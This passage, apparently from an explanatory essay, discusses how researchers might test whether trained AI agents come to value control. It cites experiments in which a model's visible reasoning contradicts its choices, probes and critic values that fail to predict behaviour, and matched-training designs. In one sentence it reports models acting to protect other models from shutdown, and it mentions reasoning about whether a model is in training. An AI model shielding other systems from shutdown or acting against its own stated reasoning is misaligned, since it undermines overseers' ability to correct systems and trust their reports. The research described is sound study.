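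A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, can also contradict what it does. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a judge found that copies of Qwen2.5 3B trained with the correct answer always in position A worked out the right answer and then picked a wrong option in 66% of the test problems, compared with 6% for copies trained with random positions. A model could similarly write that extra options are useless and still choose them out of habit. In other cases, the reasoning is hard to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI found some reasoning about tests and rewards so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

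Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that reads some quantity, such as the number of available options, from the network's internal activity. But any competent agent has to keep track of its options, so finding that number does not show that the agent values having them. A better test is to alter the internal signal and see whether the agent's choices change.

Even a stored value may not match behaviour. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. An agent acting on those estimates should have stopped at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. A high value for control in a critic would therefore be weak evidence about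 what the agent will do.

Imitation of human text complicates all of this evidence. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models learned from human data how people protect loved ones and even strangers. A model that learned a liking for control from human data might also express it in its answers, reasoning and choices, and a probe might detect it too.

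Matched training can remove much of this problem, because both copies start with whatever preference the model learned from text. Suppose that before any reward training, the travel model picks the refundable ticket for 60% of travellers with fixed plans when both tickets cost the same. After training, the copy for which refunds were useful picks it for 75%, and the other copy picks it for 58%. The 17-point difference comes from the difference in their reward training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help trace how such a difference develops.

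The rewards might still have only strengthened a preference for control that the model had already learned from human text. To test whether reward can create this preference on its own, researchers would need to run the protocol on agents never trained on human text, like the ones that collected keys.
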